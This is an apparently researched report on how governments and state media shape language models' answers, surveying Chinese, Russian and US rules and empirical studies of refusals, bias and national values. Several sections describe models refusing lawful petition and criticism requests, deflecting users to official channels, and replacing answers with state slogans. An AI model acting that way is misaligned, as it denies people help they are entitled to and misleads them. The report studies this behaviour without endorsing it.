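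In English, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mostly because independent public broadcasters almost disappeared, falling from 0.22% to 0.01% of all English pages. Controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, and state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. The recent change happened mainly because independent publishers blocked the software that collects pages for training. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, which counts the American broadcaster Voice of America as controlled throughout. With 2022 labels, the controlled share of state-media pages rose from 33% to 82%.

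### When a model looks up the answer

Many chatbots also search for and read documents before answering, which researchers call retrieval. Through retrieval, state media can affect an answer even if the developers removed all of it from the training text. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. For each question, a model was given no documents, Wikipedia articles or state media, and had to choose which claimant a territory belongs to.

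They measured how far the answers depended on the language of the question:

gap = (C − N) / N

*C* is how often answers in the language of the country that controls the territory agree with Wikipedia, and *N* is the same figure for the other claimants' languages. The gap is the percentage by which *C* exceeds *N*, so if *C* is 80% and *N* is 40%, the gap is 100%. When models read only the state media of the country whose language the question was in, the gap grew. It grew most with the outlets' English-language articles, which are aimed at foreigners, and exceeded 100% for two of the four models. The experiment can't show whether this is because those articles are more one-sided than the ones for readers at home or because the models are more easily swayed by English.

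Giving a model state media from all the rival claimants made its answers more consistent across languages, but it also led to the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, the test's standard for accuracy. However, Wikipedia isn't the final authority on who owns a disputed island, and the models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are old. A model that is better at judging its sources may be less affected by the choice of documents.

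The supply of documents is uneven too. In Li and colleagues' sample, Russia's state-controlled outlets had published 215,984 articles in English and Ukraine's had published 4,066. One Russian article said that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one said that Russia had annexed it. A search that ignores an article's source will find far more of the Russian version.

### Filtering Russian text in Latvia

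Developers can remove state media before training, as the Latvian company Tilde did for TildeOpen, an open-weight model for 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) write in *TildeOpen LLM* that they did this because Russian state-controlled media fill the public web, and then AI systems, with falsehoods. Russian is one of the languages the model is meant to serve best, and even after filtering, its training data contained more than three times as much Russian text as Latvian.

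The team first removed blacklisted websites, drawing on the work of bodies such as Latvia's media regulator. The remaining text still contained anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by which words tended to occur together. They then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

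The blacklists remove particular publishers, which a regulator can name and a critic can defend. Deleting whole subjects is much cruder, because the software doesn't check who wrote a document or whether it is true. It would remove an exiled Russian journalist's report on the war along with a Kremlin script, and it might also remove a gay Russian's memoir or a history of the siege of Leningrad. Latvia has a large Russian-speaking minority, and the filter leaves the model with less text about how such people discuss their own past. Bergmanis and colleagues test the base model on grammar, reading, knowledge and reasoning, so their benchmarks don't show whether the filter made the model's political answers more accurate.

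Filtering is therefore a political choice as well as a technical one. A Russian developer could delete everything about the war in Ukraine and explain, in almost the same words, that foreign propaganda pollutes the web. The two cases differ, because a false claim about a massacre doesn't become true when the other side also filters. But developers can appeal to that difference only if their filters check sources or claims instead of deleting by subject.

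Leaving the text unfiltered would also have been a choice, one that favours whoever publishes the most and blocks the fewest crawlers. In Russian, this gives the state a large advantage over journalists in exile. Tilde could have kept its blacklists and added independent Russian-language reporting on the subjects it deleted. That would have taken more work, and someone would still have had to decide which reporters counted as independent.

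## How governments' rules shape what models refuse and say

State media can change a model's answers without anyone giving its developer an order, but some governments also set rules for developers. China regulates every generative AI service that companies offer to its public, Russia sets conditions for developers who want an official status, and the United States sets conditions for the models that federal agencies buy. All three sets of rules concern values or ideology, but the consequences of ignoring them differ greatly between the countries.

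### China's test before launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Article 17 requires a company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launch. A laboratory that uses a model only for its own research is exempt.

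The details are in technical standards, first SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and then the national standard that replaced it in November 2025. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, describes a test in which a company submits 2,000 questions covering several kinds of risk, including political content. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them and may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords.

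A refusal counts as an acceptable response to a sensitive question, so a developer who isn't sure whether an answer about a strike stays within official limits can pass by having the model refuse. The 5% ceiling on refusals of harmless questions should discourage this, but CEIAS thinks companies probably write those questions themselves. They could then choose easy topics such as food, and the model could pass while still refusing to explain what a trade union does.

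After models launch, the regulator audits them and can fine or shut down companies. It also ran a campaign against AI abuses from April to July 2025. According to the regulator, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources as a result, and other companies got better at blocking political and pornographic content. The "interim" measures are still the basis of the system. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered.

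### Russia's optional status

Russia's law of July 2026 covers models with at least a billion parameters, which includes many that run on an ordinary laptop. As the lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko point out in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026), it doesn't ban foreign models. Only developers who want "sovereign" or "national" status have to show that their models conform to Russian law and traditional values. The check is voluntary, but passing it gives a developer access to state support and public contracts, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). The check will matter much more if the government reserves whole sectors for approved models.

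The digital ministry has drafted rules for the check, which the independent channel TV Rain found on a government website on 30 November. According to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей* (2026), a single institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would test the models at public expense. Developers would have to disclose a model's architecture and size, prove that its servers are in Russia and give the institute unlimited access. The institute would compare the model's answers with reference answers, partly using other models as judges. It would also publish its test questions and update them at most once a year.

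Kuteynikov and Popovets describe an earlier plan that involved several accredited laboratories and left the final decision to the ministry. The new rules are still a draft and would take effect on 1 March 2027, so no model has yet passed or failed. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes that the authorities haven't set specific penalties for breaking the law.

The reference answers will matter more than the list of values, which comes from a presidential decree and includes patriotism, a strong family and "historical memory". A question about a strong family can test priorities, such as whether a daughter should stay with her father, while one about historical memory can easily test a claim of fact, such as who started a war. Publishing the questions would at least let outsiders see what the state considers acceptable, though developers could also train their models to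 pass.

Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the aim was to give Russian AI "its own color". President Putin has made the stronger claim that a model trained on other people's values quietly suggests those values to its users. Mensch and the Saudi developers expressed much the same worry about American models, but it doesn't explain why the state should write the reference answers.

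### The American purchasing rule

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, dated 23 July 2025, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

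Agencies enforce the order through contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing documents such as the model's hidden instructions and test results, without handing over the model's weights. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

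A company that loses a federal contract can still sell the same model to everyone else, which is the main difference from China. But training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a company that wants federal business may change its public model as well. The order's idea of neutrality is also one-sided. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma but gives no example from the political right, so vendors have more reason to remove left-wing slant than right-wing slant.

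### Questions about Chinese politics

China's rules are the oldest of the three, and researchers have looked for their effects the most. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on social media.

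When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five other models, all American, refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

About 22% of DeepSeek's answers and 8% of Baichuan's and ChatGLM's were completely wrong, meaning they lacked the key facts, compared with 6–10% for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model questioned whether Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Another described internet controls without mentioning the "Great Firewall" that blocks foreign sites. A third wrote that Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That last answer could be censorship or an error by a model trained on little text about Liu, but in either case it would mislead a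 student who had never heard of him.

Pan and Xu's results suggest that censored training text alone, without any order to the developers, doesn't explain all of this. If it did, a Chinese model should refuse mainly when asked in Chinese, and much less when asked the same question in English. Every model did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two countries' models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so Chinese models weren't simply worse or more cautious in general.

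These comparisons make it unlikely that training text is the only cause, but it could still be a large part of it. What a model learns from Chinese text can affect its English answers, as it did to some extent when Waight and colleagues retrained Llama on scripted news. Pan and Xu also note that ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 measures took effect. That fits a regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins may also have contributed to its low refusal rate.

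Pan and Xu tested seven of the nine models in 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o, in 2025. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to what Chinese chatbots refuse today.

### Rallies, petitions and criticism

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. They wrote requests from an ordinary citizen who wanted help with something lawful and peaceful, and made three versions of each. The versions differed only in the names of two cities and the word for the government. One was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. The figures are the percentages of English requests that models refused:

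| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

For example, when asked to help with a petition in a Canadian city, Kimi set out a plan for organising it. When the same request used Chinese city names, Kimi refused and pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the activity was identical.

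The requests also differed in whether the user supported or opposed the government, and in whether she wanted to write something alone or to organise other people. For the Chinese models, averaged over all three settings, the refusal rates were:

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Research and write alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organise other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

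Refusals rose by about 27 percentage points when a request involved organising others, and by 15 when it opposed the government. The models were more likely to refuse to help with a rally for the government than with an essay against it. Asking for help organising a charity book drive, rather than writing about one, raised refusals by only 8 points, so the models weren't reacting just to gatherings.

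This resembles what Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found on Chinese social media in 2013. Censors left up a lot of harsh criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people. Rulers have a reason to tolerate criticism, since they can learn from it which officials are corrupt and which policies are failing. The models were less selective than the censors, refusing about 42% of requests to criticise a government without mobilising anyone. Three of the four Chinese models could recognise the difference. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify such requests instead of fulfilling them, these models correctly labelled over 95% as not mobilising anyone. The most likely explanation is that a company risks more trouble for answering too much than for refusing too much, although the experiment can't show this.

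In Chinese, the models refused less openly. They deflected in 23% of their political answers, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. The gap in open refusals between China and a foreign country was about 62 points in English and 20 in Chinese. It was still smaller in Chinese when Liu and colleagues counted deflections as failures to help. Counting only refusals therefore makes these models look more helpful in Chinese than they are.

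A broader comparison gave much weaker evidence of a national difference. Liu and colleagues also asked the models for help with harmful political acts, such as rigging an election, and with equally serious non-political ones, such as hacking. Chinese models were more reluctant to help with the political acts than the non-political ones by a margin 18.4 points greater than that of American models. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four would give a gap at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive American models, the gap was −0.9 points.

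This doesn't contradict Pan and Xu, who asked models for facts about China, not for help with harmful acts. But it means "Chinese models refuse more political requests" is too vague to be useful. Most people would want a model to refuse to help rig an election, so a high refusal rate on such requests isn't evidence of censorship.

American models also refused far more often when a request concerned China. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found a similar pattern when it ran tests from Australia on ten commercial models. On average, according to Osmonbekov, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% about five freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested protest flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles, but none about Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand.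 Australians can legally criticise the Thai king at home, so the model was applying a foreign restriction without a legal reason. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, which shows that developers can avoid this.

### Official phrases in place of an answer

A model that avoids a question may write about something else instead. CEIAS tested this in April 2026 by asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 places. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about that, then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and a "community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi Jinping's slogans.

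Chinese models most often replaced much or all of an answer with material about China on ten topics, including political opposition and policy towards Taiwan. On those topics, they did so in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. Kimi's rate was 41% in English and 83% in Mandarin, and GLM-5's was 8% and 62%, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 stayed at about 14% in both languages. All the models have to meet the same rules, so the companies must have some choice in how to meet them.

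Even harmless questions about Taiwan could prompt a statement of China's official position. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Readers will probably notice such an irrelevant statement, but they are less likely to notice when a model replaces one government's position on the war in Ukraine with another's.

CEIAS concludes that the topic mattered and not the country, but Liu and colleagues found that the country mattered a lot. The two tests used different kinds of prompts. A question about how Mongolia treats minorities invites official phrases about human rights, while a request to organise a petition in Toronto matters little to Beijing. CEIAS also asked each question only once, used Claude to score the answers, and sent its questions through OpenRouter, which passes them to various companies that run the models. Some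 of those companies may add their own instructions.

### Refusals from Moscow to Paris

Companies also make their models refuse political questions in countries without rules like China's. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, looked for refusals in the descriptions of political figures that Buyl and colleagues had collected. They kept only the larger models and the 2,371 people with a direct role in politics, and added Gemini with its normal safety filters. Only 3.3% of about 156,000 answers were refusals, but the refusals weren't evenly spread.

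The two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, had very high refusal rates in Russian and refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that there were many websites on the subject and linked to a search page. The 2026 law can't have caused these refusals, because it was more than a year away. Older laws on online content may have, or the companies may have been cautious because they depend on the state. A Russian model that passes the new values check may therefore behave much as it did before.

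DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about people born in China. With its filters on, Gemini refused most often about Americans and people from other rich countries, though no government had ordered Google to do that. France's Mistral refused most often in Arabic, and at least some of its refusals seem to come from a lack of knowledge. For example, when a question misspelled the name of Mussolini's mistress, Clara Petacci, the model replied by mentioning the limits of its training data.

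Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to describe Chinese figures, but it often left out praise or accusations that at least 80% of the models included. The evidence for this is weak because the models agreed on a crime, or on opposition to one, for only 9 of the 57 people born in China, and because most of the models used to set the 80% standard were Western.

### Which restrictions travel with the weights

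The Chinese measures don't bind a company in Bangkok that downloads Qwen and runs it for Thai users. The company may still get Chinese restrictions with the model, depending on how Qwen's developer implemented them.

Noels and colleagues offer a way to guess whether a refusal comes from a model's training or from a filter outside the model. DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes returned an error instead of an answer, and the Russian models often gave the same prepared sentence in response to different questions. Both suggest an outside filter. Refusals that vary in wording probably come from training. Pan and Xu also saw Ernie Bot end a conversation and delete it from the user's history, which only the company's own service can do.

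| Restriction | Where it is | In a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, omissions and official phrases learned in training | The model's parameters | Yes, until someone retrains it |
| Instructions to avoid a subject | The provider's app or service | No |
| Errors and prepared replies from a filter | The provider's service | No |
| Deleted conversations and suspended accounts | The provider's service | No |

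Developers can use several of these methods at once. DeepSeek's service returned errors, but *R1dacted*, a study CEIAS cites, found that DeepSeek-R1 also censored its answers when researchers ran it on their own computers. The two small open-weight models that Liu and colleagues tested also refused more when a request concerned China, but one was Meta's Llama, so this is little evidence about Chinese weights in particular.

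Many national projects could build on a Chinese model that avoids Beijing's politics with little harm. A Ugandan chatbot that helps farmers identify crop diseases, for example, doesn't need to discuss Liu Xiaobo. The avoidance would matter more in the Philippines, which disputes parts of the South China Sea with China. In the CEIAS test, all four Chinese models often replaced the answer with other content when asked about a country's position on that sea. If a Philippine ministry built a chatbot for schools on one of these models, it could present China's side of the dispute to students.

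Users could also lose help with politics in their own country. The Chinese models refused 24% of the lawful requests set in foreign democracies, and the American models refused none. If that reluctance is in the weights, a Thai or Indonesian citizen who wants to organise a petition about pensions might get less help from a national model than from ChatGPT. Some governments would welcome that, and they wouldn't have to pass a law or admit they had chosen it.

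The effects may extend beyond political answers to code. CEIAS cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Mentioning a sensitive subject, for example by saying the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to half. Nobody has shown that Chinese rules caused this. Programmers at a bank, for example, wouldn't think to check whether mentioning a sensitive subject had made their code less secure.

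A national team can retrain a model to remove such restrictions, as the American search company Perplexity did in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, publishing the result as R1 1776. But the team has to know which restrictions to look for, because training a model on Thai grammar and tax law won't necessarily change how it answers questions about Taiwan. The 145 questions Pan and Xu have published would be an easy place to start. The team would also have to test in its own language and count deflections as well as refusals. OpenAI promises to tell ChatGPT's users when a law has removed something from an answer, but users get no such notice when a model refuses because of another developer's training.

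Russian law lets a "national" model build on a foreign one, so a single model could carry two countries' restrictions. According to Kuteynikov and Popovets, YandexGPT 5 Pro, MTS's Cotype and T-Bank's models all started from Qwen, a Chinese model. An examiner looking for answers that offend Russian values has no reason to ask what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. A model that the Russian government approved for its independence might therefore still follow Chinese restrictions and refuse to answer a Russian student who asks about it.

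## Who speaks for a nation's values

Under Russia's draft rules, examiners would compare a model's answers with reference answers on traditional values. The Qatari team that built Fanar had raters judge answers for cultural fit. Both methods assume that a nation has values of its own and that somebody can say what they are. But a nation's people may disagree too much for one set of answers to represent them, and a government may present its own message as the people's view.

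### Two countries of a hundred people

Suppose two countries have 100 people each, and everyone answers yes or no when asked whether grown children should put their parents before their careers. In the first country 60 people say yes, and in the second 40 do. A model suits someone if it gives the same answer they do.

| Arrangement | Suited in the first country | Suited in the second | Total out of 200 |
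|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model that says yes | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Two national models that give the majority's answer | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| A model that adapts to each person | 100 | 100 | 200 |

National models suit 20 more people than the shared one, and adapting to each person suits another 80. These gains depend on how opinion splits in each country. If the splits were 90/10 and 10/90, national models would suit 180 people, and adapting to each person would suit only 20 more. If both countries split 60/40 for yes, a shared model would already suit 120 people, and national models would add nothing.

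Many requests involve other people's expectations, but the count treats every question as a matter of personal taste. For example, someone might want help turning down a blind date that her grandparents have arranged, without hurting their feelings. A model given only her preferences can't predict what they would find hurtful. For this reason, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* that developers need to consider cultural communities as well as individual preferences. Such a community could be a nation, but also a religion or a region.

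The count also leaves out people outside the conversation. If a landlord asks whether he may turn away tenants of another religion, a model that adapts to him will answer yes, and so will a national model wherever most people share his view. The tenants are harmed, but only the landlord's satisfaction is counted. Personal adaptation also requires the model to store or infer each user's opinions, which a model that gives everyone the majority's answer doesn't need to do. In a repressive country, the police could use records of those opinions to find dissenters.

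A single model that sets out both answers doesn't appear in the table either, though it might serve all 200 people reasonably well.

### How much countries differ

Psychologists disagree about how much of the variation in people's values lies between nations. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and they think this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People almost everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity seemed likely to be a value that people share within a culture and that distinguishes their culture from others.

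Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, defend the nation as a unit of analysis. They compare it to a gravitational field that pulls its members towards a central tendency. When they averaged World Values Survey answers by town and region, nationality accounted for most of the differences between those averages. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explained almost nothing further.

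Both findings can be true, because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Suppose the variance between countries' averages is 1, and the variance between people within each country is 9. Country then accounts for 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of the variation between individuals. Suppose researchers then average the same answers by town, with 100 people in each town. If each town's people are a random sample of their nation, the variance between town averages within a country is 9/100, or 0.09. Country then accounts for 1/(1 + 0.09), or 92%, of the variation between town averages.

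Akaliyski and colleagues describe what averaging removes as random noise and arbitrary variation. Some of it certainly is, since people misread questions and tick the wrong box. But some of it is real disagreement, such as that between a devout woman and her secular town. A chatbot advises one person at a time, so the 10% is the better guide to how often advice based on national values would suit the person asking. The 92% matters more for things a whole town shares, such as a school curriculum.

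How much countries differ also depends on the subject. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* used World Values Survey data to calculate how much of the variation in people's answers lies between countries. The share was 31% for questions about sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 9% for science and technology.

These shares translate roughly into the two-country example. If the proportion saying yes is 0.5 + *d* in one country and 0.5 − *d* in the other, the variance between countries is *d*² and the total variance is 0.25. Country therefore accounts for a share *v* = 4*d*² of the variance. The majority in each country is (1 + √*v*)/2, so national models suit 100 × (1 + √*v*) of the 200 people.

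| Subject | Share between countries | Matching split | Suited by national models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two-country example | 4% | 60/40 | 120 |
| Science and technology | 9% | 65/35 | 130 |
| Religion | 26% | 75/25 | about 150 |
| Sexuality | 31% | 78/22 | about 156 |

These figures are only illustrative, because real surveys cover many countries and use longer scales. They suggest that national models would be much more useful on religion and sexuality than on most other subjects. Even on those two subjects, about a fifth to a quarter of people would get an answer they reject.

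### Which Europeans the models fit

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. The researchers asked each model the survey's questions 20 times in English and used its most common answer to each question. They left out eight questions that not every model answered.

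For a person *p*, a model *m* and a question *q*, the alignment score is:

A(p, m, q) = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

If a person chooses 1 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 3, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Averaging over the questions gives one score for each person-model pair. The formula divides by the number of answer options rather than the greatest possible distance, so answers at opposite ends of the scale still score 0.2.

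The models' overall scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest, but it also tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. The differences between groups of people are more informative:

| Groups | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
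| Women and men | 0.010 |

In each row, the models fit the first group better. They also generally fit educated people better than those with less schooling. So some evidence supports a Bulgarian who complains that foreign models don't share her values, but some also supports a poor Swede who makes the same complaint.

Bulgaria probably doesn't score lower only because it has a different mix of incomes, religions and levels of education. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix, the gaps between countries barely shrank. Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. This was at least about as much as the combined effect of fifteen social characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country and the fifteen characteristics together explained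 between 27.8% and 42.8%, so most of the variation remained unexplained for every model.

When the researchers used only 21 questions on personal values, country explained much less for most models, and often far less than the social characteristics did. Each of these questions describes an imaginary person, such as one who cares about tradition, and respondents say how similar they are to that person. The full set also includes questions on gay couples' right to adopt, European unification and trust in the European Parliament. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to such questions may mainly reflect a country's political climate and media. If so, nationality matters most on the questions where governments and news outlets can influence answers most, and a national average is weaker evidence of what people would think without that influence.

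These percentages measure how closely people match a model, not how closely they match each other. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, people who answer 2 and 8 get the same match score despite disagreeing strongly. The results therefore can't settle the dispute between Fischer and Schwartz on one side and Akaliyski and colleagues on the other. They do show that "European values" or "Swedish values" is too coarse a target for a model meant to fit the whole population.

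### Asking people in four Asian cultures

A national team that wants to do better has to decide whom to ask. Yao and colleagues recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with at least 150 from each. Their dataset, Re3Culture, includes value questionnaires and answers to more than 6,000 questions about concrete situations. For each situation, participants ranked the relevant values and wrote a suitable answer, once for their own view and once for what they thought their community expected.

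Narrow samples changed the estimates of a culture's values. On the questionnaire, which scores ten basic values such as security, tradition and self-direction, groups within a culture differed by an average of 0.306 points, compared with 0.354 between cultures. The first figure is probably somewhat too high because small groups differ partly by chance. But chance alone doesn't explain why random samples from a culture were closer to its overall profile than samples restricted by age, sex, region or ethnicity. A ministry that asked only young professionals in the capital could therefore misjudge the nation's values, even if they were all citizens.

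Questionnaires were also a poor guide to concrete judgements. Yao and colleagues used each person's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a given situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Participants' priorities changed with the subject. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and social justice, but on personal life choices they gave self-direction more than three times as much weight as conformity. A language model's mistakes may have lowered the 53%, because participants mostly picked from a list of more specific values, which the model then matched to the questionnaire's ten. Even so, a model trained to match questionnaire answers might learn that Koreans value both tradition and independence without learning how to advise a woman who has a job offer abroad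 and an ailing father.

People who agree on an answer may still hold different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean participant believed information should be accurate and easy to verify, while the Chinese participant was more concerned with public safety and social order. A model trained only on their shared answer could not predict how they would differ over a true report that might cause a riot.

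Hiring local people to compare pairs of answers, as developers do in post-training, may not reveal their values either. Yao and colleagues studied an earlier collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects in which users explained why they preferred one answer to another. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A national team could collect thousands of comparisons and end up with a more helpful model that gives much the same moral advice as before.

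Using models developed in East and Southeast Asia didn't remove the need to ask people there about their values. Yao and colleagues tested LLM-jp and Swallow from Japan, EXAONE and A.X from South Korea, and SEA-LION from Singapore, alongside leading American and Chinese models. When told to answer as a member of a culture, the models matched that community's questionnaire answers more closely, but a random sample of its members still matched them much better. The tested versions of Swallow and SEA-LION were built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen, respectively, so neither is purely local.

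The researchers also trained 22 versions of Qwen on existing cultural data, and a substantial gap remained. Some of those versions were trained on only the most common answer to each survey question, which turns a 60/40 split into 100/0, as the national models in the two-country example do.

When models role-played members of a culture, their answers were usually closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants believed themselves. In Singapore, the models' answers matched those of the Chinese, Malay and Indian groups better than those of smaller groups such as Eurasians. A developer who surveys simulated citizens to save money would therefore measure perceived social expectations more reliably than citizens' own opinions.

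Models can also exaggerate how far a nation agrees. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) compared agreement among people in ten countries with agreement among ten models answering as citizens of those countries. It measured agreement by correlating the answers of every pair of respondents and calculating how much of the result a single shared pattern could explain. In the five more ethnically mixed countries, the models on average agreed with each other more than the people did on ten of twelve subjects. On religion, the models had the right majority view but overstated how widely people shared it. On science and technology, they agreed with each other but matched the people's consensus only 36% of the time. Most of the models were old, and the researchers ran them without randomness, which removes one source of variety.

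### Surveys in countries that punish dissent

Everything so far assumes that people say what they think. The economist Timur Kuran explained why they may not in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Someone's private preference is the one she would express without social pressure, and her public preference is the one she conveys to others. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes a definition of preference falsification as choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. Unlike censorship, which removes opinions from view, preference falsification involves expressing an opinion one doesn't hold.

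The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, notes that falsification can be self-fulfilling. Suppose all ten people in a village privately oppose their mayor. The first will say so regardless, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, until everyone has spoken. If the second person is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, only the first ever speaks, and 90% of villagers tell a survey that they support the mayor. The villagers' private opinions are the same in both cases. This helps explain how public support can vanish suddenly. The philosopher Loren Lomasky, reviewing the book, lists the abrupt collapse of Communist governments in Eastern Europe among Kuran's examples.

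Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much people conceal. They divide respondents at random into two groups and show one group, for example, three harmless statements. The other group gets the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". People report only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.5, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. The interviewer can't tell whether a particular person agrees with it unless that person agrees with all four statements or none.

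*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) used this method in China. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party. In the list experiments, support was between 50% and 70%, which the researchers regard as an upper limit. Minorities concealed more opposition than the Han majority did. According to the University of Southern California's Dornsife College, minorities appeared more supportive of Xi Jinping than the Han when asked directly, but the list method put Han support about 20 points higher. A model trained on the direct answers would misjudge both how loyal people were and which group was more loyal.

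Other experiments give different figures. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects several that put trust in or support for China's national leaders or government at between 62% and 77%, and an earlier one that found a gap of only four points between list and direct questions. In Russia, years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Timothy Frye and colleagues estimated support for President Putin at roughly 80% with lists and 87% with direct questions. Most of these experiments found real majority support despite repression, but usually much less than direct questions suggest.

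This is a problem for the surveys researchers use to judge models. Wedgwood and colleagues, for example, counted it as an error when GPT-5.4 missed the very high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents reported. If many of those respondents were being careful about what they said, a lower estimate could have been closer to the truth. List experiments can't easily replace the surveys, because they estimate only the share of a group that holds a view, not what any one person thinks. Developers therefore can't turn the results into training examples, as Agarwal and colleagues did with ordinary survey answers.

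The risk varies by question. Few people have reason to fear being asked whether they would care for a sick father. A question about God may be sensitive in Iran but not in Sweden. Even under an authoritarian government, surveys can reveal disagreement with official policy. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, reports that only a small majority of Chinese citizens supports military intervention over Taiwan, so a model that presented the nation as united would repeat the government's message.

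### When a value is a people's own

A rule can last because each person thinks everyone else supports it, so a value's long survival doesn't show that people hold it. Lomasky lists the centuries-long persistence of India's caste system among Kuran's examples of preference falsification.

Private agreement is better evidence. If a list experiment and a direct question give similar results, people probably aren't answering out of fear. But people can sincerely support something because they have never heard an objection to it. A citizen who has read only praise for the pension reform will support it just as much in an anonymous survey.

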